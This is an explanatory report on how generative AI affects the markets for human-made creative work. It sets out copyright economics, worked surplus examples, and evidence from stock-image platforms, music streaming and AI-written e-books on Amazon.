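# Generative AI and the market for human-made creative work: who gains, who loses, and how it could be regulated

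## What counts as a gain or a loss in the market for creative work?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, that produces text, images, music or video on request. Developers build these systems from huge collections of human-made works, including books, photographs, recordings and news articles, many of them under copyright. The systems then produce stories, pictures, songs and answers that compete with works of the same kind. Some artists and publishers have sued over this, and proposed remedies range from labels on AI-made works to compulsory payments by AI companies.

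Judging those remedies requires knowing who gains, who loses and by how much. Economists developed most of the terms for this long before AI, in arguments about copyright that start from the unusual costs of creative work.

### The first copy and the rest

A novel can take years to write. Once it exists, another printed copy costs little to make and distribute, and another digital copy costs almost nothing. In *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, Landes and Posner (1989) call everything spent before the first copy exists the "cost of expression". It consists of the author's time and the publisher's spending on finding, editing and typesetting the manuscript. This cost is the same whether the book sells ten copies or a million. Creators will go ahead only if they expect sales revenue, minus the cost of making the copies, to cover it.

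A rival who copies a book doesn't bear the cost of creating it, so the rival can sell at close to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more copy. Competition will then push the original publisher's price down to the same level, leaving nothing to pay for the writing. A publisher who expects this will not commission the book. Lunney (2026), in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright*, finds this argument in a 1586 petition, in which the London guild of printers and booksellers complained that the first printer pays for the author's work while the next one gets the text free.

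Uncertainty about demand makes the problem worse. Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, lists as a basic property of these industries that nobody knows what buyers will pay for a work until the makers have spent all the money and shown them the finished product. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, cite industry estimates that about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, with similar rates for books and music. The hits therefore have to pay for the failures, but a copier can wait and copy only the hits.

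The same ignorance makes extra works worth more than one might guess. Aguiar and Waldfogel imagine an investor who estimates each song's revenue with some error and releases every song whose estimate exceeds its cost. If the estimates were perfect, a fall in costs would add only songs weaker than any already on sale. Because they are imperfect, some of the added songs turn out to be very good. Using 2011 sales of digital tracks, they calculated that tripling the number of songs added nearly twenty times as much value for consumers under realistic forecasting as under perfect foresight. They offer the model as an illustration, and the ratio depends heavily on how well record companies can predict revenue. The same logic applies to AI, since cheaper creation adds chances of an unexpected success, but some chances are lost whenever a human creator gives up.

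### What copyright costs

Copyright addresses the copying problem by letting the author forbid copies, so the price can stay above marginal cost. The higher price pays for the work, but it also excludes readers who would have paid more than a copy costs to make and less than the publisher charges. Their forgone enjoyment is a deadweight loss, meaning that nobody else gains what they lose. Lunney has estimated that copyright adds five to six dollars to the price of a popular printed novel and over nine dollars to a digital one. Copyright also raises later authors' costs, because new works borrow from old ones, so Landes and Posner argue that protection beyond some level could reduce the number of new works.

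Lunney, a long-standing critic of strong copyright, points out that the gain from stronger copyright comes from works that would not have existed without the extra income, while the loss falls on works that people would have made anyway. Since a few hits take most of the sales, most of the extra income goes to works that would have been made anyway. In Lunney's illustration, a rule that brings in one more dollar for a song with 15,000 streams also brings in about $66,667 for a song with a billion.

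The evidence on whether copyright leads to more creative work is mixed. Lunney cites two studies that suggest it does, on Italian opera around 1800 and on Bollywood films, and about half a dozen, including some of Lunney's own, that found no fall in recorded music output after file sharing cut the industry's income. The music studies are less decisive than they look, because output can hold up when costs fall along with revenue, and recording and distributing music became much cheaper in the same years, as Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel point out in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), a volume by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened. There is less dispute that copyright reduces access.

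### Measuring gains with surplus

In an invented example, an illustrator spends 80 to make a picture and sells digital copies at 50. Three buyers would pay at most 100, 60 and 20 for a copy, so the first two buy.

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay. Here it is 50 for the first buyer and 10 for the second, or 60 in total. Producer surplus, as textbooks such as Macmillan's define it, is the price a seller receives minus marginal cost. Extra copies cost nothing here, so it equals the full 100 of revenue. Producer surplus leaves out the cost of making the first copy, which is what makes creative goods unusual. Subtracting that cost of 80 leaves the illustrator a profit of 20. From here on, total surplus means consumer surplus plus the profits of creators, platforms and AI companies, which in this example is 80.

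The third buyer goes without a picture that is worth 20 to them and would cost nothing to supply, so the deadweight loss is 20. But the illustrator cannot cut the price to 20, because three sales would bring in only 60 and the picture cost 80 to make. Raising the price from 50 to 55 would move 10 from the buyers to the illustrator and leave total surplus unchanged. Economists call this a transfer. Lunney treats the income that musicians lost to file sharing as a transfer, because consumers kept the money and spent it elsewhere. This reasoning holds as long as the music still gets made.

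### Training, output and retrieval

A generative model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer gathers a huge amount of text, images or sound and has a computer make predictions about it, such as which word comes next in a passage. The computer compares each prediction with the real passage and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the parameters capture patterns in the material, first simple associations between words and later grammar, tone and narrative coherence. The model can then produce new material that follows those patterns. No single output corresponds to a single work in the training data, and Lutes notes that researchers have found no practical way to measure how much one novel or song contributed.

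AI companies use human work in three ways, which raise different economic questions. One is training, which requires copying the works and happens before any customer makes a request. In the United States, the legality of training depends largely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original.

A generative AI system's output occasionally repeats a training work almost word for word, and then it has the same economic effects as piracy. More often, the output resembles human work only in style. Because copyright protects an author's expression but not style, AI systems could take over much of the demand for an artist's work without infringing anything. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) describes this possibility, which worries many creators.

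Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. A chatbot asked about yesterday's election cannot rely on parameters fixed months ago, so it searches the web, fetches live pages and composes an answer from their text. The publishers of those pages can be identified, which is usually not possible for the people whose work trained the model. A publisher stands to lose the reader's visit and the advertising or subscription revenue that might have come with it.

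Creators are therefore both suppliers to AI companies, which use their works in training and retrieval, and competitors, because their works sell against AI output. Even a songwriter whose songs no developer ever used could lose work to AI-made songs, and a payment for training would not address that loss.

AI-made works can displace human-made ones or expand the market. Displacement is the loss of sales or attention when buyers choose AI-made works over human-made ones. Market expansion consists of purchases or uses of AI-made works that would not otherwise have happened. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate both with recorded music. A singer who would have commissioned a songwriter but uses a cheap AI-made song instead displaces the songwriter. A beginner who could never have afforded a songwriter but now makes a record expands the market, and the record is an additional human-made work. An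 AI company earns money from both customers, so its revenue is a poor guide to how much it has added. Lunney makes a similar point about pop stars. When listeners switch to a new favourite they like only slightly better, the newcomer collects the whole audience's money for a small improvement.

### The example with AI in it

Suppose the same three buyers want a new picture the following year, and an AI version, which costs almost nothing to produce, is on sale for 5. All three like it less than the illustrator's work, valuing it at 70, 50 and 15. But the first buyer gains 65 from buying it, compared with 50 from buying the human picture at 50. The second gains 45 instead of 10, and the third, who used to buy nothing, gains 10. All three therefore choose the AI version. Consumer surplus doubles to 120, and the AI company takes 15. The illustrator, seeing no customers, makes no picture and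 earns nothing.

| | Consumer surplus | Illustrator's profit | AI company's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human illustration only | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| AI version at full value | 120 | 0 | 15 | 135 |
| AI version at half value | 52.5 | 0 | 15 | 67.5 |

Total surplus has risen by 55. Market expansion adds 15, the value of the picture to the third buyer, and displacement subtracts 40, because the first two buyers now have pictures they like less. The remaining 80 is the effort saved because nobody had to make the illustration. This saving is a real gain only if the illustrator can put the effort to some equally valuable use. If the illustrator had already finished the picture when the AI version appeared, no effort would have been saved, and total surplus that year would be only 55, less than before AI arrived.

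The last row of the table shows the longer-term result if no new human work is made, the model has nothing new to learn from, and its pictures become worth half as much (35, 25 and 7.5). At a price of 5, consumer surplus falls to 52.5 and total surplus to 67.5, both lower than in the year when only the illustrator was selling. With these numbers, total surplus falls below that year's level once the AI version has lost about 41 per cent of its value, and consumer surplus does so at about 44 per cent.

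To return at that point, the illustrator would have to win both of the better-paying buyers from the AI version. Even after the AI version's value has halved, that means charging no more than 40 each, and the revenue of at most 80 would only just cover the cost of making the picture. So over some range, buyers are worse off than they were at the start and human work is still not profitable.

This arithmetic doesn't prove anything about real markets. We would need evidence to know whether creators actually stop, and whether models get worse if they do. The example also leaves out the large cost of developing the model.

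Real valuations are harder to find. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked a sample of American adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They inferred an average value of $124.50 per user per month from the March 2026 answers. For about 115 million users, this gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's web page tracking the estimate, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The latest increase came from new users, since the average valuation fell slightly.

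These sums are large, but they are weak evidence about creative work in particular, because they cover every use of a chatbot, and the most common use is looking things up. They are also based on hypothetical offers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that theirs is not a full welfare analysis, and they subtract nothing for losses elsewhere, such as the illustrator's. Measured this way, the value of AI can also double without any buyer being better off. While the human picture is still on sale at 50, the three buyers would together need 60 to give up the AI version. If the illustrator quits, they would need 120.

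### What surplus leaves out

Total surplus counts every dollar equally, whoever gets it. OpenStax's *Demand, Supply, and Efficiency* gives a stricter test, in which a situation is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. The arrival of the AI picture is not a gain without a loser, because the illustrator loses a profit of 20. The buyers and the AI company together gain 75 and could compensate the illustrator several times over, but nothing in the market requires them to. Gains among users are also uneven. In the March 2026 survey, the median user would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month, a small fraction of the average amount.

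Consent does not affect the calculation either. The figures in the table are the same whether the illustrator agreed to the training, refused, or never heard of it. Lunney states explicitly that the economic case for copyright is based on consequences, not natural rights. Someone who believes that authors are entitled to refuse can still object even if the surplus grows. This objection is strongest when the material is a person's own face or voice. Liang and Lu recall that digital likenesses of performers, some of them dead or unwilling, were a central issue in the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike.

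Dignity is hard to price. Caves observes that artists commonly value the work for its own sake, accept less pay than they could earn elsewhere, and care how the work is done. An illustrator driven into a better-paid office job may therefore count as a success in income statistics. An economist could in principle include the lost satisfaction in the artist's surplus, but sales and profits do not measure it.

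What buyers pay reflects only part of the value of cultural diversity. It includes the variety they enjoy now, but not the benefit to later artists and audiences when an odd experiment opens up a new genre. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that human creators produce such breakthroughs fairly often because their work varies so much, and that cheap, formulaic AI work might crowd out the risky projects that lead to them. They think it equally possible that AI will make strange ideas cheaper to try.

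## Do AI-made images and songs replace human work or add to it?

Stock images are ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses, bloggers and journalists license instead of commissioning their own. One large marketplace allowed AI-made pictures in some of its markets but not others, so displacement and market expansion can be measured separately. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this difference to estimate how AI changed the number of sellers, pictures and sales.

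### A marketplace that admitted AI pictures

Buyers on the platform, which Goldberg and Lam don't name, pay a monthly subscription to use a set number of pictures. They find pictures by typing keywords such as "tennis ball". The artist receives 33 per cent of the net price of each picture used, or about $1 a picture on a plan that costs $30 for ten.

Every picture has the same price, whether a photographer travelled to take it or a model produced it in seconds. Unlike the AI company in the illustrator example, AI sellers therefore cannot undercut photographers, but they can make many more pictures and try many more subjects.

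In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept pictures made with generative AI, and the rule took effect six months later. Sellers had to label every picture made wholly or partly with AI, so the study counts partly AI-made pictures as AI pictures. The platform suspends sellers it catches hiding their use of AI. Mainly because of copyright concerns, it also banned AI from "editorial" content, meaning pictures that show real brands or accompany news.

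Goldberg and Lam used this ban as their comparison. They collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists, filed under 1,841 narrow keywords. Of these keywords, 395 were brands such as Starbucks, where the ban kept AI pictures out. Comparing only the other keywords before and after would mix up the effect of AI with everything else that changed on the platform, so they subtracted the change in the brand keywords, a method economists call difference-in-differences. For example, if monthly uploads of tennis-ball pictures rise from 40 to 90 while uploads of Starbucks pictures rise from 40 to 50, the estimated effect of AI is 40 extra uploads a month, because the other 10 would presumably have happened anyway.

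The method works only if both kinds of market would otherwise have moved in parallel. Before the announcement they roughly did, and each had about ten active artists per keyword in a typical month. But buyers took 82 per cent of new pictures in the branded markets and only 24 per cent in the rest. The estimates would also be biased if photographers moved from the open markets to the branded ones. Goldberg and Lam checked for such spillovers by giving more weight to branded markets whose pictures looked least like those in the open markets, and their results largely held.

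### Total sales rose and human sales fell

Once AI pictures could enter the market, the number of active sellers rose by 88 per cent compared with the branded markets. The number of sellers offering pictures made without AI fell by about 23 per cent, but this fall may include artists who stayed and switched entirely to AI.

Monthly images rose by 119 per cent, according to the paper's results section, and total sales rose by 48 per cent when the change in logarithms is converted to a percentage. The paper's introduction gives 78 and 39 per cent because it reads the log changes directly as percentages, which understates large increases. The log change for images was 0.786, which means that their number multiplied by about 2.2.

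A year later, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) presented new estimates from the same policy change. The estimated effects have the same directions as the earlier ones, but several are quite different in size.

| Effect of admitting AI pictures | May 2025 estimates | May 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +88% | +47% |
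| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

On the 2025 estimates, a market that used to sell 100 pictures would now sell 148, about 68 made without AI and 80 with it. So 32 of the 80 AI sales, or 40 per cent, would replace human ones, and the other 48 would be additional. On the 2026 estimates, the share of AI sales that replace human ones is lower, at about 25 per cent. These shares are rough, because averages over many markets don't add up exactly like this.

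These estimates also depend on an assumption about timing. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed every sale came in the month of upload. When they instead spread the sales over the months in which pictures typically sell, the rise in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 per cent, while sales of human-made pictures still fell by about a third. Roughly 70 per cent of AI sales would then have displaced human sales. The loss to human work is therefore much better established than the size of the market expansion.

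The share of new human pictures that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, although their estimated quality had risen slightly, so the drop in human sales was not simply due to artists uploading fewer pictures. Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers were choosing AI pictures instead. Some buyers may also have had more trouble finding the good human pictures among so many new ones. Artists reacted before the competition arrived, uploading about 14 per cent fewer human pictures in the six months between the announcement and the new rule.

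"Quality" here means how likely a picture was to sell, based on the kinds of pictures that sold before AI. By this measure, the artists who left were mostly the weaker ones. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Waikar (2025) quotes Goldberg as unsure whether driving out less competitive sellers is a bad thing. However, sales of human pictures also became concentrated among fewer artists, which suggests that some of those who left had been selling a fair amount.

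The evidence on variety is weaker. Goldberg and Lam used a Google model to turn each picture into a list of about a thousand numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists, and measured how widely the pictures in a market were spread. They report in their introduction that variety rose by 28 to 35 per cent, but in their main estimate the spread grew by 0.005 from an average of about 0.081, or about 6 per cent. Among pictures made without AI, it shrank a little. Goldberg's 2026 results, however, indicate that AI pictures cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, while human artists move into niches.

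### Niche subjects and pictures of people

Goldberg and Lam split the keywords into smaller and larger markets at the median size of 374 pictures. In the smaller markets, uploads rose by about 160 per cent and total sales by about 63 per cent. In the larger ones, uploads rose by about 85 per cent and total sales by about 35 per cent. They attribute the difference to production costs. Few people search for an unusual subject, so photographing it may never repay the cost of travel, props and a photographer's time. Once the cost falls far enough, someone will supply the pictures, and the growth in sales suggests that buyers already wanted them.

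Uploads of human pictures fell by about 13 per cent in small markets and 25 per cent in large ones. These estimates are less dramatic than the introduction's description of niche production shifting almost completely to AI. The shift was greatest in niche markets because AI added the most there, even though human uploads fell less. The share of new human pictures that sold also fell, by 7 percentage points in small markets and 4 in large ones.

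Human uploads fell less in markets made up mainly of pictures of people, by about 17 per cent compared with 23 per cent elsewhere, and fewer artists quit. The platform requires a signed release from any person whose likeness appears in a picture. A photographer can get one from the person photographed, but someone selling an AI image may have nobody to ask, even though the invented face could resemble a real person. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this gives photographers a legal way to set their work apart.

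Total uploads rose by 145 per cent in the markets for pictures of people and by about 87 per cent in the others, although I would expect such a barrier to slow AI down. AI also saves more money on pictures of people, because hiring models is expensive. Sales of human-made pictures fell by about 30 per cent in both kinds of market.

Goldberg and Lam stop short of a full welfare analysis. They cannot estimate consumer surplus because the platform never varied its price. More sales may not mean more revenue, since subscribers may just be using more of their monthly allowance. They do not follow artists to other platforms or jobs, and some of the additional sales may have come from rival marketplaces. The data end in 2024, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

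The supply of AI images has kept growing. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), Adobe's marketplace had 313 million AI images and 342 million other images by May 2025. These figures count the images on offer, which can be very different from the images people use.

### Many AI songs, few listeners

The gap between supply and use is easiest to see in music. Deezer, a Paris-based streaming service, uses software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. It received 10,000 of them a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 by that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. By October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, written for Deezer (Wendel, 2026).

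These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and most of those streams may not come from listeners. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. In a typical fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. AI helps by supplying as many songs as the fraudster needs, without anyone having to write or record them.

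If the 85 per cent rate applied to all of today's AI streams, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of streams on Deezer. Because 85 per cent is an upper figure, the true share could be higher, though not above 3 per cent.

Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it is not a neutral observer, and it cannot count the tracks that the software misses. It also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so people may hear more of them on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) gives some evidence for this. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. This could mean only one track in a large collection, but 74 per cent of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none.

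### How a shared pool spreads the loss

On the stock-image platform, selling one more AI image does not lower the payment for a photograph that also sells. Most music streaming services, including Spotify, instead put subscription revenue into one pool and divide it according to each track's share of all streams, as Hypebot's *Want to track how much money AI slop drains from artist royalties* explains.

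Suppose a streaming service's royalty pool holds €1,000 and listeners play 100,000 songs in a month, all by human artists. Each play earns one cent, so a singer with 2,000 plays receives €20. Then AI tracks attract 3,000 additional plays, while human artists' plays and subscription revenue stay the same. The same €1,000 now covers 103,000 plays, so the singer receives €19.42. Human artists together lose about €29, which goes to whoever uploaded the AI tracks.

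If the 3,000 AI plays had replaced plays of human songs, the human artists would have lost €30. So it makes almost no difference to them whether AI plays replace human plays or add to them. They avoid a loss only if the AI tracks bring new money into the pool, here about €30 from new or more expensive subscriptions. The loss is a transfer, as with file sharing, except that the money goes to other uploaders instead of staying with consumers.

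Undetected fraud can make the loss much larger. If software plays AI tracks 20,000 times and the service doesn't notice, the singer's €20 falls to €16.67. If the service detects and excludes the fake plays, as Deezer says it does, the singer gets the full €20. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on marking AI-made content, reports that fraudsters have used synthetic music to dilute human artists' earnings, citing a 2024 case brought by federal prosecutors in New York.

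Streaming services can also change the royalty formula. In late 2023 Spotify announced that tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year would stop earning royalties. It also planned to charge for fraudulent streams, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025). Under this threshold, someone who uploads 10,000 AI songs that each get 50 plays a year would earn nothing, but so would a human beginner whose only song gets 800. Not much money is involved. CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023) reports Spotify's public statement that 99.5 per cent of streams already went to tracks above the threshold, and the size of the royalty pool stayed the same.

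### A forecast of much larger losses

The best-known estimate of musicians' potential losses comes from CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters, composers and other authors. CISAC announced in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) that 24 per cent of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, with a total loss of €10 billion over five years. CISAC commissioned the study and used it to call for stronger protection of creators.

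PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) estimated how much of each kind of income AI would replace, for example 30 per cent of digital royalties and about 22 per cent of those from television and radio. These rates were based on interviews and workshops with collecting societies, industry experts and Deezer. They are informed guesses by people who mostly stand to lose from AI, and nobody had measured them in a market.

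PMP Strategy expects AI music to take about 20 per cent of the revenue of traditional streaming services by 2028. It put the share for all music streaming at around 5 per cent in 2025. On Deezer, AI tracks made up about 0.5 per cent of streams in November 2025 and 1 to 3 per cent in October 2026, though most of those streams were possibly fraudulent and therefore unpaid. Shares of streams and shares of revenue are different measures, and Deezer is one service with unusually strict rules. Even so, AI music would have to grow enormously within two years to reach the forecast. The number of uploads has grown about that fast, but genuine listening is still very low.

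The forecast could be partly right even if it is wrong about streaming. Of the €4 billion that PMP Strategy expects creators to lose in 2028, only about €0.9 billion comes from music streaming. Much of the rest comes from background music for videos, television programmes, games and shops, bought by businesses that want something suitable at a low price. PMP Strategy expects AI to take around 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, which supply ready-made music for such uses. These libraries are the closest musical equivalent of a stock-image marketplace, and Deezer's figures do not cover them.

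The 24 per cent "at risk" is a loss compared with what creators would have earned in 2028 without AI, so it does not necessarily mean a fall from their present income. PMP Strategy expects creators' share of streaming revenue to drop from 8.2 per cent in 2023 to 6.4 per cent in 2028, while the market grows from €36 billion to €57 billion. Their streaming income would still rise from about €3.0 billion to €3.6 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

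PMP Strategy expects AI music to replace about €10 billion of streaming revenue from human work in 2028 and to add only €1.4 billion. Displacement would then account for nearly 90 per cent of AI music's streaming revenue, compared with somewhere between 25 and 70 per cent of AI sales on the stock image platform. A higher share is plausible for streaming because subscribers pay a flat fee, so extra listening brings in little extra money. But this split is also an assumption about a market that hardly exists yet.

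### Commissioned work and attention

When a client uses a chatbot or image generator instead of hiring a writer or illustrator, the AI-made work is never listed or sold on a marketplace, so researchers have to look for jobs that disappear. The first studies compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In their review of this research, Goldberg and Lam report that the largest effects appeared in writing and coding jobs that were easy to automate, citing Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, Hui and colleagues, and Wiles and colleagues.

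Those studies describe the tools of 2022 and 2023, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from a general slump in hiring. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) attempts a cleaner test, using data from a Chinese platform where clients order artwork. The unexpected leak of an advanced image model cut the cost of anime-style pictures much more than that of other genres, so the other genres could serve as a comparison group, as the branded keywords do for stock images.

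Some commissioned work looks more exposed than music. CISAC forecasts that 56 per cent of the income of translators and adaptors for dubbing and subtitling will be at risk by 2028, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for screenwriters and directors. The same doubts about the forecast's reliance on interviews and CISAC's interest in the result apply to these numbers.

More recent evidence comes from Pixiv, a site where artists post anime- and manga-style work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) tracked established artists who did not take up AI as a main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted significantly less. Comic artists, who need a consistent style across panels, were less affected. That protection may not last, because it depends on image generators being poor at keeping a style consistent.

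Viewers paid less attention to the illustrators' posts after the launch, so AI can displace human work even where nothing is sold. Kim and colleagues found that competition from AI pictures also mattered directly, with uploads falling most among illustrators who drew characters from franchises, such as Pokémon, that AI users had flooded with pictures. Illustrators more exposed to AI also began to avoid tags common on AI pictures and to draw from a wider range of franchises, much as the photographers in Goldberg's later results moved into niches.

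## How much do readers gain from AI-written books?

The stock-image platform never varied its prices, so researchers could not use its data to estimate how much buyers gained from AI pictures. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) does estimate how much readers gained from e-books that contain AI text. It studies e-books on Amazon, which has over two thirds of the world's e-book market.

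### Three times as many new books

Anyone can publish an e-book on Amazon without a publisher's approval. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes a man who has put 445 books on sale there, all written by ChatGPT. Some have never sold a copy, and he tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows.

Reimers and Waldfogel counted the new English-language e-books in each of Amazon's 30 categories. About 100,000 appeared each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Growth varied widely by category. Travel had nine times as many releases in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022, while literature and fiction had only 1.3 times as many.

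Amazon requires authors to tell the company if a book contains AI-generated text but doesn't tell buyers, so the researchers had to detect it themselves. They drew a random sample of 331,360 books, weighted to represent the ten million e-books released from 2020 to 2025. For 48,193 of these, they ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They classed a book as an AI book if Pangram flagged any part of the preview. This includes books only partly written by AI, though just 5 per cent of previews mixed AI and human text.

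By this measure there were almost no AI books before 2023. They made up 23 per cent of new releases in 2023, 34 per cent in 2024 and 53 per cent in 2025. The number of other books stayed between about 1.2 and 1.5 million a year, close to the 1.3 million released in 2022, so AI books account for nearly all the growth.

### Fewer readers for each book

Because Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much people used a book from its number of customer ratings. AI books had an average of six ratings and other books had 83, but many of the other books had been on sale for longer. Among books from the same category and month, AI books received 61 per cent fewer ratings, after an adjustment for time on sale. Their average score was also about 0.2 stars lower.

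This gap may overstate how much using AI reduces a book's appeal, because the people who use AI differ from those who don't. To separate the effect of AI from these differences, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released since 2008 in eight narrow subcategories, such as world history, US travel and romantasy (romance set in a fantasy world). They checked 9,120 of the recent ones for AI. More than 40 per cent of the books by authors who had published nothing before 2023 contained AI, compared with about 10 per cent of those by earlier authors. Among the earlier authors, the less successful ones used AI more.

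In 2023, AI books in these subcategories received 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books. When the same author published both kinds, the AI books received 35 per cent fewer. By 2025 the gaps had narrowed to 78 and 29 per cent. In both years, a little over a third of the gap remained when the author was the same, and the rest reflects who chooses to use AI.

Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the smaller gap between the same author's books with and without AI to better technology, since authors' previous experience with AI did not explain it. The evidence is weak, because the change from 35 to 29 per cent is well within the margin of error. The comparison could also be misleading if authors use AI mainly for the books they care about least.

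### More releases, less money for each

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI drove established authors out. Authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 released more books from 2024 onwards than before AI, after allowing for how output usually changes over a career. The latest version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), adds that these authors' output of non-AI books held steady. In the markets for pictures, by contrast, human creators produced less. But these findings for authors are based on counts of books, and an author can release more books while earning less.

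*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses a large publisher's daily sales records for 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full texts through Pangram. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20 per cent of titles, 12 per cent of sales and 11 per cent of revenue. The share of titles is lower than in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample partly because this sample leaves out non-fiction and books that hardly sold.

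The number of these novels that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew about 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew about 9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Some fall was likely even without AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in it was new at first, but later many were older books whose sales had faded.

A better comparison uses only each book's sales before release and in the first 90 days after. On this measure too, novels with no AI text earned less if they came out later. Across all novels, revenue per book fell most in the genres where AI had spread most, and the pattern reversed in fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and spread least. These are correlations, and genres can lose readers for other reasons, but they are consistent with a loss to human authors that a count of releases would not show.

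### From ratings to consumer surplus

To estimate the gain to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel used a logit model, a standard tool for inferring how much people value products from how many choose each one. Every book has a "quality", which means its appeal to the average reader at its current price. Readers also have individual tastes, which the model treats as random. Each reader picks a favourite book or buys nothing, an option with a quality of zero. In the plain version of the model, consumer surplus is proportional to

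ln(1 + the sum of exp(quality) over all books),

where the 1 represents buying nothing.

Suppose 100 human-made books are on sale, each with a quality of −3. The average reader would rather buy nothing than any particular one of them, but with 100 to choose from, most readers find something they like. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the sum is 4.98 and the surplus is ln(5.98), or 1.79. If 200 AI books with a quality of −6 are then added, each adds only about 0.0025 to the sum. The sum rises to 5.47 and the surplus to ln(6.47), or 1.87. Tripling the catalogue therefore raises readers' surplus by only about 4 per cent.

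In this model, 7.7 per cent of people choose the AI books, while the human books' share falls from 83.3 to 76.9 per cent, so more than four fifths of the AI books' readers would otherwise have bought a human book. If the AI books were as good as the human ones, readers' surplus would rise by 55 per cent instead of 4, but the human books' share would drop to 31 per cent.

The plain logit model has a well-known weakness. A new book takes customers from other books and from people who would have bought nothing, strictly in proportion to their numbers. In reality, someone looking for a novel is more likely to switch to another novel than to give up on reading. A nested logit model allows for this by grouping the books together. The surplus is then proportional to

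ln(1 + S^(1 − σ)), where S is the sum of exp(quality/(1 − σ)) over all books.

The parameter σ (sigma) measures how readily readers substitute one book for another. When σ is zero, the model is the same as the plain one. When it is close to one, the books are almost interchangeable, so an additional book adds very little value. Reimers and Waldfogel use a value of 0.443 from their earlier research on book reviews. With this value and the same final sales as in the example, the gain from the AI books falls from about 4 to about 2 per cent, and about nine tenths of their readers switch from human books.

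For the real estimate, they treated the adjusted number of ratings as sales, inferred each book's quality from it, and compared the surplus from each year's releases with and without the AI books. These are the results in the May 2026 version:

| Year | New e-books | AI share of releases | Gain in surplus (σ = 0.443) | Gain if books are weaker substitutes (σ = 0.25) | Gain if books are closer substitutes (σ = 0.75) |
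|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 3.2% |

These gains imply that AI books attracted roughly 1 per cent of the use of new e-books in 2023, 6 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the 12 per cent share of sales in the study of self-published novels, although the two samples are quite different. The gain is smaller than the share of use because, without AI books, many readers would have found another book they liked almost as much.

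The percentages are also relative to the surplus from that year's new e-books, not from reading in general. Most readers can choose from decades of older books as well, so AI books must have added much less than 7 per cent to the total value of the books available.

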